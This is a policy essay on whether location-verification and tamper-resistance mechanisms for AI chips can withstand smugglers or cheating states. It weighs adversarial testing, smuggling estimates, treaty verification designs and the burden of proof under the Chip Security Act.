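A mathematical proof can cover attacks that no tester would think of, but only within its model. Spectre broke the proven confidentiality of the seL4 kernel, although no one had found a mistake in the proof or changed the kernel. It exploits the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need, which can make running time depend on secret data. The proof's model did not include this behavior.

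Testing might not have done better than the proof, because testers can overlook the same danger as the people who wrote it. Processors had worked ahead in this way for years before researchers recognised the risk, so a team that attacked seL4 in 2014 would probably have missed it too.

Spectre also showed that naming a missing property is easier than defining it. Böhme explains that seL4's developers could try to keep running time from revealing secrets by forbidding the processor to work ahead when its next step depends on a secret, which would address Spectre. They could also require that secrets not affect which data is in the processor's fast local memory, which would address a related attack, Meltdown. Neither rule covers every hardware shortcut that might leak information through timing, and manufacturers keep adding new shortcuts.

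A proof is still valuable because it reduces a security claim to a list of assumptions. If the proof is correct, the mechanism has the proven property whenever all the assumptions hold, so it is at least as likely to have the property as the assumptions are to all be true. With nine independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, that chance is at least 63%. Testers can concentrate on the weakest assumptions, which gives them a better chance of finding a flaw than searching the whole system.

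Some results about location checks look like proofs but depend on measurements. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose putting a 5G radio inside the AI chip's package, so that a verifier can time replies through a nearby base station without relying on the server's software. Someone might move the chip and relay its messages through optical fibre. The longest distance they could hide is:

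> *c*_f (*T* − *T*_min) / 2

Here *c*_f is the speed of light in fibre, *T* is the longest reply time that the verifier accepts, and *T*_min is the fastest reply time from an honest chip. In simulation the two times differed by 2.60 milliseconds, which gives a distance of about 260 kilometres. Rajaraman and colleagues call this "an empirical estimate and not a security guarantee", because both times come from a limited number of simulated replies. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the chip's package, but a smuggler would have a strong incentive to try.

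### Have outsiders tested any oversight prototype?

Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has offered $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, including a prototype that must locate chips to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometres and provide "robust protection against sophisticated spoofing attacks". Tests in cooperative data centres would be enough to check the prototype's accuracy, but not its resistance to spoofing.

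Longview's description of an existing prototype shows why it asked for both. The prototype trusted the server's main processor, which the chip's holder controls. Longview said researchers still had to assess whether an attacker could extract the prototype's key, and how accurate it would be if someone deliberately delayed its replies.

Longview also offered money for adversarial testing of location checks, tamper-resistant enclosures and the security features already in chips such as the H100. It wanted testers either to find vulnerabilities or to "credibly demonstrate" their absence, including to observers without technical training. No test can demonstrate that a mechanism has no vulnerabilities, but testers could tell those observers how many of the deliberately planted flaws they found. That result is easy to understand and gives some idea of how much the testers might have missed.

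The call requires testers to work closely with the developers, which should improve their access but could make them less independent. Longview's ideal applicant would reduce that risk by running its own attacks, holding several competitions over time and bringing in well-resourced outside experts. People who use different methods are less likely to miss the same flaws.

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published an adversarial test of a complete oversight prototype. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated the relay attack on their own system. It rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away, but the simulated network had no other traffic. They have not yet simulated their defence against an attacker who imitates a base station. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has set up a laboratory for governance hardware, but it expects to release its first design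 in late 2026 and to work towards prototypes after that.

Companies may have commissioned tests and kept the results private, and researchers who attack a prototype without success may see little reason to write a paper. Outsiders can't estimate *d* for a test they know nothing about, so such tests shouldn't change their view much.

Independent researchers have published attacks on components that some mechanisms need, including successful attacks on server processors in 2025. Those successes lower the probability, before any testing, that a prototype relying on the processors' keys is secure. Tee and Happel's fingerprints don't rely on a stored key, so the same attacks aren't evidence against them, but nobody outside the project appears to have published an attempt to fake a fingerprint.

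## Whether a laboratory attack defeats the policy

If a research team defeats a complete location check on an H100 in its own laboratory, using only the access a smuggler would have, it refutes the claim that no smuggler can defeat the check. The check might still keep many chips out of China, because the team has shown only that an attack can succeed under its own conditions. Like a prototype, a laboratory attack doesn't show what happens when people try to repeat it on thousands of chips.

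Supporters of chip oversight rely on this gap. Ansari argues that even a state with specialised laboratories could not economically tamper with thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari considers protection against companies and criminal groups good enough if evading it costs more than complying.

Attack methods can spread and get cheaper. The first team to break a chip may need a year, but later teams can follow its published work, and the equipment for the 2025 attacks on server processors cost about $1,000 or less. The attacks still take labour, though, so whether they defeat the policy depends largely on how much work the attacker has to repeat for each chip.

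### One chip at a time or all at once

Suppose a smuggler moves 1,000 chips to China and needs every one of them to pass a location check. The smuggler's method works on each chip with probability 0.99, and success on one chip is independent of success on the others. The chance that all the chips pass is:

> 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

That is about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten chips would fail.

Now suppose the method exploits a flaw that all the chips share and has a 99% chance of working. Either every chip passes or every chip fails, so the chance that all 1,000 pass is still 99%. The first method is a *per-chip break* and the second is a *general break*. The table shows the chance that a whole shipment passes one round of checks.

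| Chips in the shipment | Per-chip break, 99% reliable | Per-chip break, 99.9% reliable | General break, 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% | 99% |

An attack that must be repeated on each chip can still work fairly well for a small shipment, but the chips have to keep passing checks. Ten chips checked monthly face 120 checks in a year. If each check carries an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of passing them all is about 30%.

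A smuggler might improve these odds by practising. Attackers can test their methods in secret on replicas and use only those that prove reliable, as Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. A smuggler who found that a method had failed on ten chips could also leave those ten in Malaysia and ship the other 990. The calculation applies only if the smuggler can't tell in advance which chips will fail.

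It also assumes that officials treat a single failure as a sign of smuggling. If 1% of compliant chips also fail, ten failures in a shipment of 1,000 look normal. Officials could still spot the smuggler if honest customers' chips soon recovered while the smuggler's kept failing.

The two kinds of break also differ in cost. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates chip smuggling from indictments and press investigations, lists an order of 4,800 chips worth about $180 million at manufacturers' prices that sold for about $230 million. Another order of about 2,000 chips, worth about $50 million, sold for $103 million. The markup, which had to cover shipping, shell companies and profit, was roughly $10,000 per chip on the larger order and over $25,000 on the smaller one.

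A break that cost $30,000 per chip would have made both orders unprofitable, although buyers might pay more if chips became scarcer. A general break that cost $5 million to develop would have added only about $1,000 per chip to the cost of the larger order, and almost nothing to the cost of the next order.

A method for copying keys out of chips may work on every chip of a given model, but if each chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat the work for each chip. Exploiting a flaw in the software that answers the check might not require that repeated work.

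A vendor's mistake can also cause a general failure. In 2021 Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the cryptocurrency mining limit from RTX 3060 graphics cards in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the software, as TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* reported, but TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter* predicted that miners would keep using copies. If a vendor made a similar mistake with a location check, the verifier could reject the faulty version, unless attackers could forge the chips' reports.

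### Export enforcement can tolerate leaks

The Chip Security Act's sponsors don't claim that it would stop all smuggling. In March 2026 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Huizenga asked the Commerce Department to start requiring technical measures before the bill passed, and they conceded in their letter that "no tool is foolproof" (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). The committee text from the same month requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman).

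Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also backs the bill, has described a more demanding goal. According to Eastland, she said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" so that officials can tell which country it goes to. An attack that only a few smugglers could carry out would defeat Warren's goal, but the measures could still achieve Cotton and Huizenga's.

How much leakage is tolerable depends partly on how much smuggling there is already. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, based on a model that extrapolates from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips would account for about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year.

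Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers moved about 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. Its median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Ansari quotes a 2025 paper by Haydn Belfield saying that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant". That view is hard to reconcile with even the low end of Epoch AI's range. But Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected, partly from figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

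CNAS's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If location checks had halved smuggling that year, they would have kept about 70,000 chips out of China, though as many would still have arrived. Nobody could have confirmed the reduction from CNAS's estimates, because both 140,000 and 70,000 are well inside its range.

The benefit would be smaller if the main smugglers could afford a general break. Two alleged schemes account for about 130,000 of the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. One involved servers worth $2.5 billion, so a $5 million general break would have added 0.2% to the cost. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and large schemes may be more likely to be discovered than small ones. Still, the list suggests that a check that stopped every small reseller could miss most of the chips.

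The damage from a general break also depends on how long it lasts. CNAS's median estimate implies about 12,000 smuggled chips a month. If every smuggler used the same flaw and the manufacturer fixed it after three months, about 35,000 chips would have got through before the fix, compared with about 280,000 if nobody noticed the flaw for two years.

Researchers who publish an attack, or report it privately to the manufacturer, can shorten that period. A smuggler who finds the same flaw would want to keep it secret. A laboratory attack may therefore help enforcement even though it reveals a weakness in the mechanism's security, provided the manufacturer can repair the flaw.

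Fixing the flaw could expose chips that had already passed a location check. Chips have to keep responding to these checks, whereas border inspectors get only one chance to stop a shipment. Once the manufacturer fixed the flaw, chips in China would start to fail the checks or stop responding. Officials couldn't get the chips back, but they could find out who had bought them. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender once can also reveal earlier shipments.

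### A treaty may depend on a single chip

A treaty to limit AI development would face a different adversary. If the United States and China agreed not to train certain models, the party with a reason to cheat could be a government, with its own chip laboratories and the cooperation of its companies. It might also need far fewer chips than a smuggler does. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, distinguish violations by how many devices the attacker has to compromise:

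| What the attacker wants to do | Devices to compromise |
|---|---|
| Break rules on developing models | A large number |
| Break rules on fine-tuning or using models | A few, or more to do it at scale |
| Copy a powerful model out of protected hardware | Possibly one |

An attack that must be repeated on each chip is a poor way to train a forbidden model on 10,000 chips, but it is adequate for stealing a model from one. In that case the laboratory attack would itself be the violation. Its chance of success is 99%, and nobody can recall the copies of the model.

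Aarne and Petrie's proposal, flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), is meant to make even one successful attack very difficult. The earlier *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a sealed enclosure that holds each AI chip and a second processor, which examines everything that enters or leaves the chip and can block whatever breaks the agreed rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and permanently disables the chip.

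Petrie and colleagues want these devices to withstand tampering by states. In 2024 they were confident that some version was technically feasible but uncertain how secure they could make it. They were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, which they said wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. It could therefore show that such a device is feasible, but not that it is secure enough for a treaty.

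Ansari finds the same problem across much of the field. Many of the mechanisms a treaty most needs are among the least mature of the 20 in the taxonomy. On-chip meters, cryptographic records of how a model was trained, flexHEG and built-in off-switches still require research and development. Ansari calls a system that lets a training run start only when several governments approve "speculative". The main exception is on-site inspection, which Ansari rates as deployable now.

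Ansari cites an estimate that developing on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that getting them into enough data centres would take another four years. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, without a survey of engineers or new tests, and secret work by chipmakers or governments may be further along. But the broad comparison is probably right, because engineers have already used timing to locate real servers, whereas Ansari reports that neither flexHEG nor the off-switch design has yet been tested against physical attacks.

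Ansari responds by lowering the standard from tamper-proof to tamper-evident. A state might be able to attack its own chips, but the attack should leave traces that inspectors can find later, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. This could work well against a forbidden training run that takes months and thousands of chips, because inspectors might find the traces before the run ends. It would help much less with a stolen model, because the thief could already be using it elsewhere by the time inspectors arrived.

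### A design that doesn't trust the chips

Cankaya goes further and avoids relying on the AI chips' own protections. The proposed system assumes that each government, together with all its companies, may be trying to deceive the other. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Simple devices on a data centre's network cables compute a digital fingerprint of all the traffic that passes.
2. Both governments keep the fingerprints, while the data centre's operator keeps the traffic itself.
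3. The inspecting government later picks some fingerprints at random and asks the operator for the matching traffic.
4. The operator feeds that traffic into an isolated set of computers, some trusted by one government and some by the other.
5. The computers check the traffic against the fingerprints, rerun the AI work that supposedly produced it, and compare their results. Only a short verdict leaves the site.

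Someone who had copied an AI chip's signing key would gain little here, because the system doesn't depend on that key. An attacker would have to defeat the cable devices, the reruns and the physical guards at the same time, and do so at every attempt. Cankaya also assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so that one detected failure could ruin the whole effort. Cheating doesn't pay if:

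> probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

On this view, a breakable system can still deter a state from cheating. A 20% chance of detection is enough if the state's loss from getting caught would be more than five times its possible gain.

The state may escape those consequences if it can blame a malfunction. Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray, and that a treaty would collapse if every error counted as a violation. The two governments would need to test the system for innocent failures and agree in advance how to investigate any other mismatches.

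Cankaya calls the paper a working draft that still needs criticism "on the drawing board" before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. The proposal depends on guards and inspectors having access to the data centre. A treaty could provide that access, but the owner of a secret cluster of smuggled chips would not allow it.

### What a second check adds

Additional checks can make even a general break less damaging. Suppose a smuggler's method has a 99% chance of getting all 1,000 chips past the location check for as long as they are in use. Unannounced inspections have a 30% chance each year of discovering that the chips are missing. If the two checks fail independently, the smuggler has a 69% chance of evading both in the first year (0.99 × 0.7), and a 34% chance of evading both for three years (0.99 × 0.7³).

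Inspections can fail too. Cotton and Huizenga note in their letter that the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used dummy servers to fool auditors. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited a press investigation that found smugglers had deceived inspectors after receiving notice of a visit. A 30% chance of discovery might therefore be realistic for surprise visits but much too high for announced ones.

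Random tests can also help against a general break that starts in a factory. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because a hidden backdoor could spread through a whole production run without anyone tampering with individual chips. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, testers would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of picking at least one. Testing three in 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%. But if the attacker needed only one compromised device, testers would have a 0.3% chance of picking it even at the higher rate.

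These figures hold only if testers can recognise a compromised device when they examine one. Cankaya cites researchers who demonstrated a hardware backdoor that would be nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. If testers can't see the backdoor in one device, testing more devices of the same design would add little. Aarne and Petrie also want outside researchers to attack randomly chosen devices, and expect intelligence agencies to look for the people planning the deception.

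Avellar and Grunewald propose sending inspectors only where a timing check finds something wrong. This saves money, but it makes inspections depend on the timing check. A smuggler who made every diverted chip pass the timing check would give officials no reason to inspect, so one attack would defeat both checks. Commerce could prevent this by choosing some sites for inspection at random, regardless of their timing results.

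## Who has to prove what, and to what standard

Nobody yet knows how well location checks would resist determined smugglers, but Congress and the Commerce Department have to decide whether to require them. Their decision depends partly on the burden of proof, the rule for which side must supply evidence to get its way, and how much. If supporters carry the burden, doubt about whether the checks work is a reason not to require them, but if opponents carry it, the same doubt is no reason to wait.

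Industry groups want supporters of hardware-based oversight to carry the burden of proof. In their 2025 letter, the trade associations asked that any mechanism be shown to be secure and scalable before Congress required it. The bill's sponsors would rather put the burden on the chip companies. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* summed up the new bill's answer to that claim as "Prove it".

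### How far the Catch-22 goes

The CAIS Action Fund's complaint of a Catch-22 is a fair reply to the demand for validation at global scale. Some problems, such as timing servers that can't cope with millions of chips, appear only in wide use. If a law can't require a mechanism until it has been validated globally, and only a law would bring it into global use, no evidence could ever be enough.

A company can break the circle by deploying a mechanism voluntarily, as Nvidia did with Fleet Intelligence, or the government can require one in stages. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce set different rules for different regions, so it could start with one country and extend the requirement only if few compliant chips failed the check. If the check worked properly at all of 60 randomly chosen sites there, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the country's sites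 had problems. That would be a reasonable basis for adding a second country, though not proof that the check works at global scale.

The associations' demand for adversarial testing isn't circular, because testers don't need anyone to deploy the mechanism first. They need some chips, a timing server and the access a smuggler would have. They wouldn't have to wait long for a prototype to attack, either. According to *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the H100 prototype used only off-the-shelf software. Its builders described themselves as "a small team of generalist software engineers" who made it in a few weeks.

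The Fund dismisses further study as a delaying tactic because Nvidia has admitted that the technology is feasible. Nvidia's admission answers a request for a feasibility study, but not the complaint that nobody has tried to defeat the check.

Independent teams could attack the candidate mechanisms without holding up the law, because the Act would give Commerce a year between enactment and the final rule. Supporters could reply that real smugglers will reveal their methods only after a rule gives them a reason to cheat. This is partly true, since hired testers have less to gain and may miss things, and it is a reason to keep testing after deployment as well.

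Treating the mandate itself as the experiment also has a drawback. Experience can show that a security measure is inadequate, but not that it is unnecessary (Herley's ratchet). For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement for the bill's whole text, would have had Commerce evaluate every year whether new mechanisms should supplement or replace the existing requirements. It didn't tell Commerce to consider dropping a requirement without replacing it. If Congress wants to learn from deployment, it could name a result that would end the requirement, such as a false-alarm rate still above 1% after two years.

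### Who holds the evidence

Another approach is to place the burden of proof on whoever holds the evidence, as courts sometimes do when one party has much better access to the facts. Nvidia, for example, knows how often the chips in its tracking service fail to report, while an outsider would have to buy chips and build a network to find out.

This imbalance has harmed the public debate. The Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but its member Nvidia had already demonstrated a location feature in private, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

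Representative Bill Foster's account suggests that Nvidia was also more positive in private. *MIT Technology Review* published it on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." The account rests on his word, since there is nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

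Foster cosponsors the bill, so he has an interest in the outcome. But he has designed chips, so he probably didn't misunderstand a technical answer. He had also told Reuters in 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Eighteen days after his account appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its location software. The announcement makes his account more believable but also less important, since the announcement is better evidence that Nvidia can track its chips.

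It isn't clear how much the representatives were conceding. The Act allows audits and company certifications as well as timed checks, and the "this" in "of course we can do this" could mean any of them. Newsroom America reports that *MIT Technology Review* thought the remark went further than anything Nvidia had made public. Yet the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Perhaps the difference is between a feature that engineers could build and one that would satisfy this bill. On either reading, Nvidia conceded only feasibility and made no promise that a smuggler couldn't undo the feature.

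Like Nvidia, the H100 prototype's builders and the government have unpublished evidence. The builders could report how many chips they tested, at what distances, and how often the check failed. Foster told Reuters that some credible reports of smuggling had not been publicly disclosed. The government could probably publish totals without exposing its sources.

A rule that relies on the holder of the evidence to produce it lets the holder choose what to show. Nvidia might report failure rates only for large, well-run data centres. A company that opposed a requirement might build a poor version of the mechanism and present its failures as proof that the idea was bad. Outside auditors would therefore need access to the underlying records. There may be little existing evidence about resistance to attack. Testers have to produce it by attacking the mechanism, and the most useful things Nvidia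 could give them are chips and documentation.

### How sure is sure enough?

Even with all this evidence, officials would have to act under some uncertainty. Suppose for now that a mechanism either works or fails. Let *p* be the probability that it works, *A* the cost of requiring one that fails, and *R* the cost of refusing one that works. Requiring the mechanism has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and refusing it has an expected cost of *pR*. Requiring it is better when:

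> (1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If refusing a good mechanism is three times as bad as requiring a useless one (*A* = 1, *R* = 3), the threshold is 0.25. If the reverse is true (*A* = 3, *R* = 1), it is 0.75. Two officials who agree about every test, and who both think a location check has a 50% chance of working, could therefore still disagree about whether to require it.

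Under this rule, someone who wants to be 95% sure before requiring a mechanism must think a mistaken requirement is 19 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. The associations have never given a threshold, but "highly secure" suggests a high one.

Industry's view of the costs does lead to a high threshold. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, as saying that tracking could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". Critics also cite the risk of new security holes, and they tend to think little smuggling takes place, which would make *R* small. According to Infobae, when *MIT Technology Review* asked Nvidia about tracking in October 2026, the company avoided the question and sent a statement calling the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

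That position has become harder to hold. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He conceded that smuggling happens, but not that it happens on the scale supporters estimate.

Supporters set a low threshold because they think a location check is a cheap software update and smuggling does great harm. The Fund also argues that without location verification the government must either restrict exports broadly or tolerate smuggling. Commerce announced a broad restriction on 17 November, when it said it would limit how many advanced chips companies can send to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia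 had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business." If a working location check would have let Commerce impose narrower limits, refusing one is expensive for chip companies too, and they should use a larger *R*.

Supporters may be using too small an *A*. The Fund says verification would allow the United States to export more chips to trusted partners, and the 2025 draft likewise mentioned "increased flexibility in export controls". Suppose officials approve another 100,000 chips because they trust a location check, and smugglers who can fool it divert a fifth of them. China then gets 20,000 chips it wouldn't have got without the check. A check that replaces other restrictions should therefore have to meet a higher standard than one added to them.

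Who weighs the consequences also matters. A chip company pays for compliance and loses any customers who object, but most of the harm from smuggling falls on other people. The Fund quotes David Sacks, whom it describes as the White House AI czar, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Congress has to consider both the company's losses and the harm to others. Much of the disagreement about *R* is about how dangerous it would be for China to have more AI chips, which no test of a location check can settle.

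A mechanism may also work only partly. Suppose it costs *C* whether it works or not, and would prevent harm worth *B* if it worked perfectly. Then *A* = *C*, *R* = *B* − *C*, and the threshold becomes *C*/*B*. For a mechanism that works only partly, *p* becomes the share of the harm that officials expect it to prevent. A check that costs a tenth as much as the harm from smuggling is worth requiring even if it prevents only a fifth of that harm. A laboratory attack lowers the expected share, but not necessarily below the threshold.

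A good adversarial test can bring people with different thresholds to the same decision. Suppose everyone gives a check a 30% chance of withstanding the smugglers who matter, and agrees that it is useless if it can't. Someone with a threshold of 25% would require the check, and someone with a threshold of 75% would refuse. A team then attacks it, with a 90% chance of finding any flaw that exists. If the team fails, the probability that the check is sound rises to 81%, and both people should require it. If the team finds a flaw that the manufacturer can't fix, both should refuse. If a team with only a 10% chance of finding a flaw failed, the probability would rise only to 32%, and neither person would change their decision.

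Testing first can be better even if we weigh the losses as supporters do. With *A* = 1, *R* = 3 and a 30% chance that the check is sound, requiring it at once has an expected loss of 0.7. If officials wait for the stronger team's result, the chance that they will require a flawed check is 7%, which gives an expected loss of 0.07. If waiting also loses a tenth of the benefit of a sound check, that adds 0.09, for a total of 0.16. The advantage of testing first would shrink if Commerce could withdraw a failed requirement quickly and cheaply. But the test might cause no delay if it fitted into the year before the final rule.

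### The standard in the Chip Security Act

The Act's wording sets a lower standard than the associations wanted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted by Rehman, would require mechanisms that enable reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The techniques would have to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law. The final text was not yet public on 4 December, but Eastland reports only minimal changes.

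A working demonstration can help show that a technique is *feasible on the date of enactment*. That standard would keep Commerce from basing the initial requirement on technology that engineers only hope to build, such as licensing circuits that have no prototype. It is less clear whether one prototype is enough or whether a product must be ready for customers. The answer matters little for Nvidia's location software, which customers already use, but it could matter a great deal for chip fingerprints, which researchers have tested on a few dozen chips.

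The demand for reliability applies only "to the maximum extent practicable," so Commerce couldn't insist on a perfect check. But a company couldn't escape the requirement by showing that the best available check is imperfect, and "maximum" suggests that Commerce should not settle for a weak check if a more reliable one is practicable. The word "appropriate" lets officials weigh costs without stating what threshold they used.

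The July 2025 draft also used the "feasible and appropriate" language, but it called only for mechanisms that "implement location verification", without specifying how reliable they had to be. The March 2026 text therefore set a more demanding goal while allowing for mechanisms that fall short of it.

Neither version would make anyone show that a mechanism resists a named attacker before the initial requirement takes effect. The 2025 draft was stricter about later improvements. Before requiring an enhanced mechanism, Commerce would have had to examine its feasibility, scalability, reliability and effectiveness, look for new vulnerabilities, and estimate what defeating it at scale would cost. The decision rule gives a reason for this difference. Stronger mechanisms may need new hardware, which costs more than a software update and is harder to remove, so *A* is larger and the threshold should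 be higher.

Rehman complains that the standard for improvements has become too easy to avoid. Under the March text, Commerce "may" require them, whereas the original bill used "shall". Commerce would have two years to finish its assessment and two more to act on it, so better mechanisms might not become mandatory until four years after enactment.

The committee also shifted more of the burden of proof onto exporters. Under the 2025 draft, a licensed exporter had to report a chip after obtaining "credible information" that someone had moved, diverted or tampered with it. The March 2026 text instead calls for a report, even without evidence of diversion, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The CAIS Action Fund's assurance that companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion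 or tampering fits the earlier wording better than the later one.

This change makes it harder for a smuggler to benefit from switching a chip off. It also makes completeness more important, because any honest chip that stays silent too long could trigger a report.

### What each claim requires

Congress could also place the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim about a mechanism, whether for or against it.

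| Claim | What its maker has to show | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It can work | One working test, with the chip, software and conditions described so that others can repeat it | An assurance that it would be easy to build |
| It works at scale | Failure rates for honest chips across many sites, networks and chip generations, including chips that never replied | The number of chips enrolled |
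| It resists a named attacker | Failed attacks by capable, independent testers with that attacker's access and budget, and an estimate of how likely they were to find a flaw | Successful checks on cooperative customers |
| It cannot work | A physical limit or other reason that rules out every practical design | The failure of one prototype |
| It is broken for this purpose | An attack that the expected adversary could afford to use on enough chips, and that the manufacturer can't repair in time | An attack that needs access the adversary won't have |

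The table leaves out "potentially infeasible" because no prototype can refute it. Someone can always suggest that the next requirement will be impossible to meet. The Semiconductor Industry Association could make its objection testable by naming the requirement it has in mind and the conditions under which a mechanism would fail to meet it.

The same rule would apply to supporters who call location checks "proven technology". If they mean that the checks can work, they can point to the H100 prototype. If they mean that the checks work at scale, they need failure rates from Nvidia's 100,000 processors, not just the number of processors. If they mean that the checks resist smugglers, they have to specify which smugglers and provide the test results.

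The burden of proof can also shift as evidence arrives. A critic of an untested security claim doesn't have to supply an attack, because whoever made the claim hasn't yet given anyone a reason to believe it. Once strong testers have tried and failed to break the mechanism, a critic who still thinks it is weak should say what they missed. If someone breaks it with the access a smuggler would have, the manufacturer has to show that it can repair the flaw on chips already abroad.

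Supporters don't have to prove a mechanism secure to favour requiring it. Someone who would support a requirement with at least a 25% chance of success, and who puts the chance at 30%, can consistently back a location check that nobody has tested against smugglers. But that person should describe it as a gamble worth taking and expect that it will probably fail.
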